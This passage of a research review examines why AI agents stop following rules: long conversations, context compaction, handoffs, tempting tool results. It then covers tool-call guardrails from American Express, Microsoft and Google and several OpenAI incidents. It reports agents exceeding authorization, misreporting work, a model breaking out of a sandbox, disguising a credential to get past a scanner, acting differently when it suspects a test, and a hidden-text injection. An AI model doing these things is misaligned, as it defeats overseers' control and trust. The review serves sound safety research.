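But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were in a test and more often if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the models recognising an evaluation, a cue that could be missing in deployment. The principles also had no weights, and an agent can break a rule about the order of calls without acting covertly. For example, an agent that openly refunds a customer before verifying them breaks Rule 1.

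### Trained policies in altered environments

Research on safe reinforcement learning measures more directly whether agents still keep to a trained limit when conditions change. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes. They used eight algorithms that maximize reward while keeping safety violations under a limit, including one that adjusts a weight λ during training to meet the limit. Each agent trained on a single patient and then treated others who respond differently to insulin.

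On the training patients, the agents from seven of the eight algorithms met the researchers' two requirements, keeping blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. On new patients, none of the seven met either requirement. The share of time in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and the risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth algorithm had already done badly on the training patients.

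Kwon and colleagues then added a filter that predicts the effect of each recommendation and makes dangerous ones less likely. For two of the algorithms, the filter raised time in range by about 14 percentage points among patients with type 2 diabetes who used insulin pumps. It helped less when the underlying policy was poor, because it only adjusts that policy's probabilities. For some patients without pumps, it made blood glucose more variable.

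Most of the limits in this study concern the patient's condition, so they aren't sequence rules. Training did penalize agents for exceeding a daily cap on interventions, which is similar to the shop's limit on emails. The results cover blood glucose, but not how often the agents exceeded the cap with new patients.

Other experiments keep the kind of environment the same and change the rule. In *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), an agent receives a temporal formula and has to satisfy it by visiting letters on a grid or coloured regions on a floor. Some of the formulas did not appear in training. *SpecRLBench* (2026) compares several methods for this task and finds that performance drops on formulas that require longer sequences or automata with unfamiliar structures. These experiments test whether an agent can follow a new rule, but the shop also needs to know whether its agent will keep following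 a rule it has already learned.

Language-model agents have similar trouble with new environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in some environments and tested them in others with unfamiliar tasks and actions. Most did better than before training, but the gains were smaller than in familiar environments, and in some cases performance fell. The paper measured task success, so its results don't show whether the agents followed any procedure.

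*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) counts one kind of ordering mistake, which is attempting an action before its preconditions are met. Its agents do household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld, where they must, for example, open a drawer before taking something out of it. The paper compares its own training method with an existing one, GiGPO. In familiar scenes, the agent trained with the new method attempted slightly more actions too early than the GiGPO agent (about 41 compared with 37), but it exactly repeated a failed action less often (10 times compared with 19). In unseen scenes, it made fewer such mistakes than the GiGPO agent, and its success rate barely changed, while the GiGPO agent's fell noticeably.

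A game blocks an action whose precondition hasn't been met, so the agent gains nothing from the attempt and learns immediately that it failed. But when an agent breaks Rule 1, the refund to the unverified customer goes through and may even please the customer.

None of these experiments measures how often a trained agent breaks a fixed sequence rule when the environment changes and the agent has something to gain by breaking it. AgentLTL's tasks with renamed tools come closest, but the agent gains nothing by breaking the rule in them. The shop could run this test by training its own agent on Rule 2, then removing the reminder from the lookup tool in some runs, raising the bonus for speed in others, and counting the missing log entries among the runs that contain a lookup.

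## Experiments that change the context and keep the rule

An agent can stop following a rule even though its model and the rule stay the same. The conversation may grow longer, a program may replace the older part with a summary, or a tool result may suggest an attractive extra step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes the amount of text a model can take in at once from the system's ability to keep information from one step to the next. The model may still receive a rule from the start of a session and not follow it, or it may no longer receive the rule.

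### Eight formatting rules in a long conversation

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) studied rules that stay in the conversation. In each of 4,416 trials, a model helped to debug a web application. At turn 2 (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), the model read a file with eight rules about the form of its replies. Three rules required replies to begin with the word "STATUS", include the incident number, and end with an audit tag. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person, and the word "however".

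The user kept asking the model to continue the investigation. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident. A program then checked the report against all eight rules by matching text.

The experiment had three arms. In the plain arm, the model had only three debugging tools. In the cloud arm, it also received descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools that it didn't need, which lengthened the average conversation at turn 5 from about 2,600 tokens to about 12,600. In the padding arm, it instead received 20 descriptions of monitoring probes, which had a similar structure but didn't mention cloud operations. Comparing the cloud arm with the plain arm measures the effect of the extra tools, and the padding arm helps show how much of that effect comes from length alone.

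In the plain arm, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It always included the opening word and the incident number, but it included the audit tag slightly less reliably, in 93% of reports at turn 16. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less often as a conversation gets longer but continue to follow requirements.

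The study covers 12 models, but only four have results for each rule. The table gives their compliance in the plain arm at turns 5, 16 and 25.

| Model | No bullet points | Incident number | Audit tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73%, 33%, 20% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 93%, 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60%, 27%, 10% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 47%, 40%, 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77%, 60%, 63% | 37%, 97%, 100% | 43%, 80%, 87% |
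| Gemma 4 31B | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Mistral fits the conclusion best. Qwen also used more and more bullet points, but it left out the required audit tag in more than half of its reports. Nemotron got better at meeting the requirements as the conversation went on.

Even Mistral kept most of the prohibitions. At turn 25, it still avoided "however" in every report, the first person in 97% and headings in 87%. The large drops in compliance were on the rules against bullet points and code blocks (from 100% to 53%), which models tend to use in technical reports anyway. The strength of the habit a rule goes against may matter as much as whether the rule is a prohibition.

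For the other eight models, the data show only the share of reports that broke at least one rule. In the plain arm, this share rose between turn 5 and turn 25 for five of them, for example from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B. It fell from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already broke a rule in every report at turn 5, so their share could not rise.

Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of its 363 trials across the plain and cloud arms. Long conversations therefore don't weaken these rules in every model, and the scoring program doesn't flag violations in every model. Nobody has established why Gemma broke so few rules. Gamage suggests the cause could be its training, its architecture, or a provider that keeps re-inserting the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The last is doubtful because the rules were in a file, not the system prompt.

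### Why attention is only a hypothesis

Gamage attributes the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text when it produces the next token. In this explanation, the rules get less weight as more text follows them, until the model returns to its usual behavior. The study doesn't measure this, because the services that ran the models don't expose attention weights.

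The padding arm doesn't fit the simplest version of the account. Its tool descriptions were longer on average than the cloud arm's (620 tokens compared with 482), so they should have diluted attention at least as much. But length accounted for only 38% of the extra tools' effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, so the meaning of the added text seems to matter too. The padding arm included only these two models and has no separate results for each rule, so it can't explain why Mistral started using bullet points.

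Imitation is another possible cause. Each time a model includes the incident number, it leaves itself an example to copy. Avoiding bullet points leaves no such example, and one bulleted list at turn 10 can still be copied at turn 16. Gamage accepts that the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Giving a model a long artificial history in which every reply obeys the rules would help separate them, since imitation would then favour compliance. The study also doesn't adjust for report length, and a longer report has more room for a bullet point.

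If the same asymmetry applied to tool calls, the shop's agent might lose track of the limit on emails in a long session but keep writing log entries, because the trace would be full of them. A manager who checked only the log entries would find nothing wrong. Gamage gives a similar warning about audit tags. But the experiment tested only the form of replies, which a program can check one at a time without knowing the earlier ones. Even for a simple ban on revealing passwords, the rate of decline is unknown.

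### Summaries that leave out the rule

Context compaction can remove the rule from the conversation. Chen (2026) measured what agents do afterwards in *Governance Decay*. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. Ordinary work followed, and then a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, for example an outside address in the recipient field.

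In the study, seven models each did nine tasks under seven conditions, with three runs of each combination, for 1,323 episodes. The table gives the share of violations in three of those conditions. Each figure for a single model comes from 27 episodes.

| Model | No rule stated | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
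| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a visible rule, but compaction raised the average violation rate to 30%. Agents given no rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so on average compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

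DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never received the rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while discarding the rule. DeepSeek's difference could be chance, since it broke the rule in 16 episodes after compaction and 10 when it had never received it. The overall effect is better supported. In a larger run of 1,080 episodes with five of the models, the violation rate rose by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

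The size of the effect depends on how the software shortens the conversation. Chen used short summaries in the main test. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of summaries kept the rule and agents broke it in 7% of runs. With a limit of 15 words, 23% kept the rule and agents broke it in 28% of runs. Agents broke the rule in 38% of runs when the software kept only the most recent messages, and in none when it also kept the oldest message. The rule was near the start of these sessions, so a rule that arrived halfway through might not survive this method. Shortening the conversation repeatedly also increased violations, which occurred in 78% of runs after four rounds.

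### Company rules and common safety norms

Five of the nine tasks used rules that a model couldn't guess, such as a spending limit of $100 or a ban on emails in any language but English. In these tasks, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points. The other four used common safety norms, such as not reading out a secret key or deleting a production database, and compaction raised violations by only 6 points. Violations did not rise in two of those four, which tested disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off audit logs.

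A model that refuses to disclose a social security number probably learned to refuse in training, so it doesn't need the rule in its context. It has no such reason to refuse a $120 purchase. The shop's limit of two emails is more like the spending limit than like a safety norm. Training the agent on the rule, as Elkoussy and Perez did with their workflows, might help the agent keep following it after compaction, but Chen didn't train any models.

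Because of this gap, an agent may look almost unaffected by compaction if the tests cover only dangerous requests that the model would refuse anyway.

### The summary and the agent that reads it

Compaction both shortens the conversation and drops the rule, so either change could cause violations. Chen separated the two effects using GLM-5.1. The model never broke a visible rule in an uncompressed conversation of about 5,900 tokens. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs. Putting the rule back into the same summary reduced violations to 0%.

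This is the best evidence in the study that the missing text causes the violations, because everything else in the summary stayed the same. It comes from one model, but ordinary compaction shows a similar pattern. Three language models judged whether the rule had survived in 81 compacted sessions, though one was useless because it marked the rule as missing every time. By majority vote, the rule survived in 18 sessions, and the agents broke it in none of them. They broke it in 40% of the other 63.

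GLM-5.1 had no violations in the main test, where it worked from its own summaries. Chen had three models act on one another's summaries to find out whether this result was due to the agent or the summaries. The table gives violations of the company rules, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
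| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rules in about half of the runs when it worked from another model's summary, so its good record came largely from its own summaries. Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the agent, causes the failure. The agent seems to matter too, since the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. But a developer who tests only the agent would miss the larger part of the problem.

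Software that developers already use can have the same fault. When the summarizing component of LangMem, a memory library for agents, was used, DeepSeek broke the rules in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%. DeepSeek broke the rule in every run with a component of AutoGen, an agent framework, that keeps only recent messages.

### Putting the rule back

The simplest remedy is to store the rule outside the conversation and reinsert it, word for word, after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. It reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time, which is under 0.5% of a conversation of 10,000 tokens or more.

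Repeating a rule could also make an agent refuse harmless requests. Chen tested this with permitted versions of the tasks, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase below the limit. Agents with the pinned rule completed 99% of them, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule only in its original place. Pinning also worked when the relevant rule was one of 16.

Putting the rule in the system prompt had the same effect in Chen's tests, because the software kept the system prompt intact. Violations didn't rise after compaction, whereas they rose 50 points when the rule came in a user's message and 33 points when it came from a tool. Pinning is therefore most useful for rules that reach the agent during a session. It needs a rule that can be quoted, so it can't preserve unwritten expectations.

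Gamage also recommends restating the rules at least every 10 turns for Mistral Large 3 and every 7 for Qwen 3.5. Compliance with the ban on bullet points falls below 50% at roughly these points, so reliable compliance would require restating the rules sooner. The estimate for Mistral is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5 to 16.7 turns. Gamage does not report testing the recommendation. Chen's results show that re-inserting a rule works when it has disappeared from the conversation, but a model that ignores a rule still in the conversation might ignore the repeated copy too.

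To follow a sequence rule after compaction, an agent needs both the rule's text and a record of its relevant past actions. Suppose the shop's agent has already sent two emails when compaction replaces the conversation with "refund paid, customer informed". The software then reinserts "at most two emails", but the summary doesn't include the number already sent, so the agent may send a third email and break Rule 3.

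None of Chen's nine tasks can reveal this failure, because the rule and the final request contain everything the agent needs to decide. For example, whether a purchase exceeds $100 doesn't depend on earlier purchases. A $100 budget for the whole session would have been a sequence rule, and a summary could have kept that rule but lost the running total.

The shop should therefore insert the automaton's state together with the rule. A program that has read every call, such as a runtime monitor, should supply the state, since a language model's summary may get the count wrong.

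### Handing work to another agent

Information can also get lost when one agent passes a task to another. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use "constraint drift" to describe cases where a rule stated at the start no longer governs what the agents do. For example, a ban on deleting files outside one folder may turn into "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary. An agent with permission to read a configuration file may also pass the job to another agent, which then edits the file.

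They describe five overlapping forms of drift. In memory drift, stored text loses or distorts a rule. In authority drift, a permission widens as agents delegate work. In information-flow drift, private data reaches a message or tool that it shouldn't. In accountability drift, the record no longer shows why an action was allowed. In utility-induced drift, an agent gives up a rule to do better at the task, for instance by deleting a failing test and reporting success. This is similar to an agent accepting a penalty in exchange for a larger gain.

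In one study, researchers applied different checks for leaks of private information to 4,979 stored traces of agents working in healthcare, finance, law and business. Without any check, 27% of the final answers leaked private information, as did messages between agents in 69% of the traces. Filtering only the final answers cut their leak rate to 3% but left the rate for messages at 69%. Checking messages and memory as well reduced the share of traces with any leak to about 6%.

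These figures show how much a check on the final answer can miss. They don't show a rule weakening over time, because the replay measured where information went, not whether the agents still had the rule. The agents' runs were already over, so they couldn't react to the checks. A live agent might have failed its task without the missing information, or sent it another way.

Sequence rules can also fail when several agents share the work. Suppose one of the shop's agents handles refunds, another handles deliveries, and each sends the same customer two emails. Both obey Rule 3 on their own traces, but the customer gets four emails. Giving each agent a copy of the rule doesn't prevent this, because neither has the full count. They need a shared count, which a monitor can keep if it reads both agents' calls in order.

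A handover can also hide the automaton's state for Rule 1. If one agent verifies the customer and passes on only "refund order 12", the second agent can't tell whether anyone has verified the customer.

Li, Ma and colleagues propose storing each rule as a signed record with a version, scope and check. Agents would pass a reference to the record along with the task, and a program would run the check before any critical action. For Rule 1, the record would also have to include the verification result.

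### Temptation without forgetting

An agent may also take an unwanted action when it has all the relevant information. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks in which an agent can complete the user's request with a few permitted calls, but a tool result makes another, unauthorized call look useful. They tested 13 models and collected 25,207 trajectories, their term for traces.

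In one task, the user asks for a poll to find a meeting time. The agent has to create the poll, check the votes, close the poll and report the winning time. The tool output that lists the votes also includes a note that voter profiles are available, and another tool's output includes a note that nobody has sent calendar invitations. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished the task but also fetched the profiles, sent invitations to four people in the user's name and saved a summary to memory. Its final message listed the invitations and the summary as completed work. Qwen3.5-397B did this task four times without any of the extra steps.

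Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the five Qwen models completed over 90% of the tasks, more than any of the others, and made at least one unauthorized call in 43% to 61% of their runs. The weaker models did this less often, in many cases because they did little. Llama 4 Maverick made any unauthorized calls in only 3% of its runs and completed 27% of the tasks.

The unauthorized calls were rarely necessary. For 555 of 644 tasks (86%), Cao and colleagues found at least one successful run without such a call, among up to four attempts by each of eight models. Of the remaining 89 tasks, models completed 35 only with an unauthorized call and never completed the other 54. Still, on average, only about a third of the attempts at a task succeeded without an unauthorized call.

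This differs from forgetting because nothing disappears from the conversation, and many of the tasks have no written rule to forget. The boundary comes from what a reasonable professional would do, so some cases are debatable. For example, the poll task asks the agent to make the follow-up "feel appropriate" for the team, and a user might welcome the calendar invitations. A human reviewer checked 20 of the tasks and found no explicit ban in their instructions. Re-inserting the rule worked very well in Chen's experiment, but it isn't possible when nobody wrote one.

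Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The automatic check accepted a task only if agents made an unauthorized call in at least two of eight trial runs, and a language model revised tasks that failed the check. The trial runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B, which later had the highest rates of unauthorized calls within their own families, perhaps because the tasks were tuned to elicit such calls from them.

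The order of calls affects how the agent gets into trouble, since the result of a permitted call is what tempts it. But a program checks each call separately against a list of unauthorized ones, and a single match counts as drift. A test for the shop would need a sequence rule. The refund tool might report "satisfaction survey not sent" when the agent has already sent two emails. Rule 3 and the count would both be visible, so forgetting couldn't explain a third email.

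Putting more structure around the model didn't solve the problem. With software that first writes a plan and then carries it out, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate of unauthorized calls fell from 61% to 8%, but its success rate also fell from 93% to 24%.

### Distribution shift as an explanation

Attributing all these failures to distribution shift is an interpretation. A model might have learned to follow rules in short conversations and then been given long ones, or summaries, that its training didn't cover. But none of these experiments compares the test sessions with the training data, and the companies behind the models don't publish enough about that data for anyone else to do so.

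Compaction has a simpler explanation. An agent can't be expected to obey the ban on outside emails when it no longer has it, however well its training covered summaries. The learned policy is still relevant, because training could teach the agent to ask whether any company rules apply before it sends a contract to an outsider. But the missing sentence should be fixed first, since Chen's restored summary brought violations to 0% without any change to the model.

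Distribution shift is a more plausible explanation for the long conversations, where compliance fell even though the rule was still present. Gemma might have kept complying because its training included more conversations like these. But imitation of earlier mistakes could produce the same decline in Mistral, even if long conversations were common in its training. A developer could test this by training two copies of an open model on the same rules, one with short sessions and one with long, and comparing their compliance at turn 25.

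A model may make the unauthorized calls even without a shift from its training conditions. If training rewarded thorough work and never penalized opening an extra record, the model could have learned to fetch the voters' profiles in familiar conditions.

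## Reports from deployed systems

Researchers built every task in these experiments, and most of the customers, tools and files were simulated. Companies that build or use agents have also published how they state rules for tool calls, along with a few accounts of agents that acted against instructions.

### A workflow check before each call

American Express checks each requested tool call against the completed steps and the limits on repetition, a system it calls Tool Sequence Guardrails. Teams can set the required steps and the limits in a configuration file without changing code. After a rejection, the agent can complete the missing step, revise its plan, or escalate the case.

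These are sequence rules. The shop could state Rule 1 as a required earlier step and Rule 3 as a limit on repetitions. Rule 2 doesn't fit, because the guardrail checks calls and a forgotten log entry produces none. If the shop's workflow ended with a call such as "close case", the shop could require the log entry before that call.

The design has no weights, so it would block a third email just as it would block an unverified refund. The account comes from American Express's technology blog. It includes no results and doesn't say whether the company uses the guardrail for its own agents.

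### Required, forbidden and ordered calls in tests

Microsoft's reference page *Grader* describes a tool that checks recorded traces and so can't stop a call. A developer lists which calls must occur, which must not, and which must occur in a given order. The trace passes if it meets all the conditions and fails otherwise.

The ordered list "verify, then refund" differs from Rule 1. It requires the trace to contain a verification and a later refund, which in LTLf is F(v ∧ X F r). Trace B fails, as it should. The trace l r v r passes because its second refund satisfies the condition, although its first refund breaks Rule 1. A run without any refund fails, although Rule 1 allows it. This last difference matters less in a test, where the developer usually knows whether the task calls for a refund.

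The ordered list also matches a call when the agent makes it, before the tool returns a result. If the customer fails the identity check and the agent pays the refund anyway, the trace still contains the two calls in the right order.

For Rule 2, the developer could require the log entry to be the last call. Every trace that passes then satisfies the rule, but the trace v l r g e fails because it ends with a harmless email. No similar requirement works for Rule 3, because the developer can set a minimum number of calls or forbid a call entirely, but can't set a maximum.

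Conditions on arguments can also miss violations, because the grader compares only text and treats numbers as absent. If a developer forbids refunds of 500 and the agent sends the amount as a number, the condition never matches and the trace passes.

The grader has no weight setting, but a developer could put each rule in a separate grader and combine the results with weights, as the compliance score does. Microsoft's documentation page explains what the grader does but gives no evidence of how well developers' rules work.

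### A language model as the judge

Google's semantic governance policies are rules written in ordinary language. According to Google Cloud, a gateway intercepts each tool call that the agent's model proposes and sends it to a second language model, along with the user's request, the conversation and the company's rules. The second model checks whether the call obeys the rules and fits the user's request, then returns "allow" or "deny". A denial replaces the call with a message to the agent.

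The model judges one call at a time but can use earlier steps. One of Google Cloud's examples permits shipping requests only for addresses "that have been previously validated", which has the same form as Rule 1. Another rejects refunds above $75, which the model can check from the call alone. For Rule 3, the model would have to count the emails in the conversation. Rule 2 doesn't fit here either.

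In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* reported that the feature was in preview and described Google's example of an agent for a finance team. The team's only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may be sent only to company addresses. The judge permits an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

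Help Net Security also quotes Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, who wrote that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. This could matter a lot if an agent keeps retrying. Suppose the judge denies an unverified refund 99% of the time, and the agent requests it five times. An automaton would deny all five requests, but if the judge's verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one request gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

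Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* recommends starting in "dry run" mode, in which the judge records its verdicts and reasons but blocks nothing, so a company can check the verdicts for mistakes before relying on them. The judge also adds to the number of tokens a run uses. In the guide's sample record, judging one refund takes 1,859 tokens.

Google stores the rules outside the conversation, so context compaction can't remove them, but compaction could still remove the evidence the judge needs. If a summary leaves out the identity check, the judge may deny a refund to a customer whom the agent has already verified. Sehrawat's advice to put facts such as the earnings date in the agent's standing instructions would help with fixed facts, but not with an identity check that happens during the run.

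None of the settings is a weight. Google Cloud advises companies not to word rules as "Try to avoid...", which is how most people would express a soft rule in English. It also tells them to avoid contradictory rules. Software could check LTLf formulas for contradictions, but the people who write these rules have to find the contradictions themselves.

Google uses a simpler control for its office software. According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), outside agents will have to connect through Google's own interfaces from February 2027. These interfaces ask the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email or changing who can open a file. Each confirmation covers a single call, so the user would have to keep track of earlier calls, such as how many emails the agent has already sent. The control does allow exceptions, much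 like DECLARE's optional rules, but it has no danger levels.

| Control | What the rule covers | Weight | Who wrote the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express's guardrail | A sequence, checked before each call | None | The company's technology blog |
| Microsoft's grader | Single calls or a sequence, checked after the run | None; pass or fail | Microsoft's documentation |
| Google's semantic governance policies | One proposed call, judged with the earlier conversation | None; allow or deny | Google's documentation, and a news report quoting a Google engineer |
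| Google's confirmation step | A single call | None; the user decides | A news report on Google's announcement |

Every account in the table comes from the company that developed the control or relies on that company's statements. None gives a rate of missed breaches or false alarms, so the accounts show what rules developers can write but provide almost no evidence of whether agents follow them.

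### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when employees had limited, monitored access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a mathematical conjecture.

One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model found a significant improvement and followed the benchmark's instructions. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness that let it post to GitHub.

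OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen what it disclosed, and six later record submissions cite it.

A single post to GitHub breaks the rule "post only to Slack", so that rule isn't about a sequence of actions. The order of actions mattered more in another case, in which the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and a scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner and said so in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that each step in a run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result that nobody would approve.

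The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trace for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The published description doesn't mention formal rules or weights, so the monitor may be closer to Google's judge than to an automaton.

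OpenAI tested the changes by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all low severity, but it gives no numbers. The replays didn't reproduce the original runs exactly, so the model may sometimes have behaved differently by chance.

The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the low-severity examples was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it could run. Someone who rated the command by what it could have done might have given it a higher severity.

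OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It was still adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often.

### A model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint, includes an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and was worse about going ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

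CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* repeat these findings, but both rely on the same Journal report, so they don't confirm it independently. The problems appeared in internal tests, and the case is evidence of what a developer found serious enough to stop a release. Because the model never reached the public, the case isn't evidence of how an agent behaved with customers.

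OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. Both results can be correct, since they come from different tests. They suggest that developers shouldn't treat staying within scope as one quantity that a single evaluation can measure.

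Other incidents that year involved different models. During a cybersecurity test in the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its training systems, expanded monitoring and strengthened its alignment training.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. The monitoring detected the contact but didn't prevent it, and a monitor that only raises an alarm leaves time for more calls.

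### Rates, causes and whether weights would help

These incidents show that agents sometimes act against instructions during a company's own work, not only in tasks that researchers designed to tempt them. One well-documented case is enough to show this, and it also gives developers something specific to test. OpenAI used its incidents this way.

We can't calculate a breach rate because OpenAI hasn't published a denominator. Suppose the shop announces three unverified refunds. That is 1% if the agent handled 300 refund requests, but one in a million if it handled three million. The count also includes only the breaches that somebody noticed, so it could rise from three to ten because the shop installed a better monitor, even if the agent's behavior hadn't changed. Companies also choose what to disclose, so a company with no published incidents may have a careful agent or may have chosen not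 to report them.

The cause is often just as uncertain. OpenAI attributes the GitHub post to the model's persistence, but that explains how the model got out of the sandbox better than why it chose GitHub over Slack. The model may have lost track of the Slack instruction during a long run, since OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in such runs. Or it may have had both instructions available and followed the wrong one. Repeating the run and restating the Slack instruction just before the post would help separate these explanations, as Chen's restored summaries did for compaction. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the disguised credential, because the model wrote that it was trying to get past the scanner.

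The weighting of rewards in training may have led GPT-6.1 Astra to overstep. Jain told the Journal that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, and that OpenAI has to balance this against keeping the model within scope. If training had rewarded finished tasks more and left the penalty for unauthorized steps unchanged, the model could have become both less lazy and more likely to overstep, just as a busy season can raise the gain from skipping a log entry above the penalty of 3. But OpenAI hasn't published the rewards, and other changes in training could produce the same pattern. According to Digital Trends, the company still planned to investigate the cause.

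For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI can work out whether a weighted rule would have prevented any of these incidents. A higher penalty in training might have made the model ask for permission more often, or it might have brought the laziness back. A weight in a monitor would probably not have stopped the GitHub post. The model got around a sandbox that was already supposed to block all outside access, and a monitor's weights have no effect on calls that never pass through it.

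OpenAI could narrow some of these gaps by publishing figures that its new monitor probably already produces: how many sessions it reviewed, how many it paused, and how many of the paused sessions users allowed to continue. The last two would give a rough false-alarm rate. To estimate how many breaches the monitor missed, someone would also have to read a random sample of the sessions it never paused.
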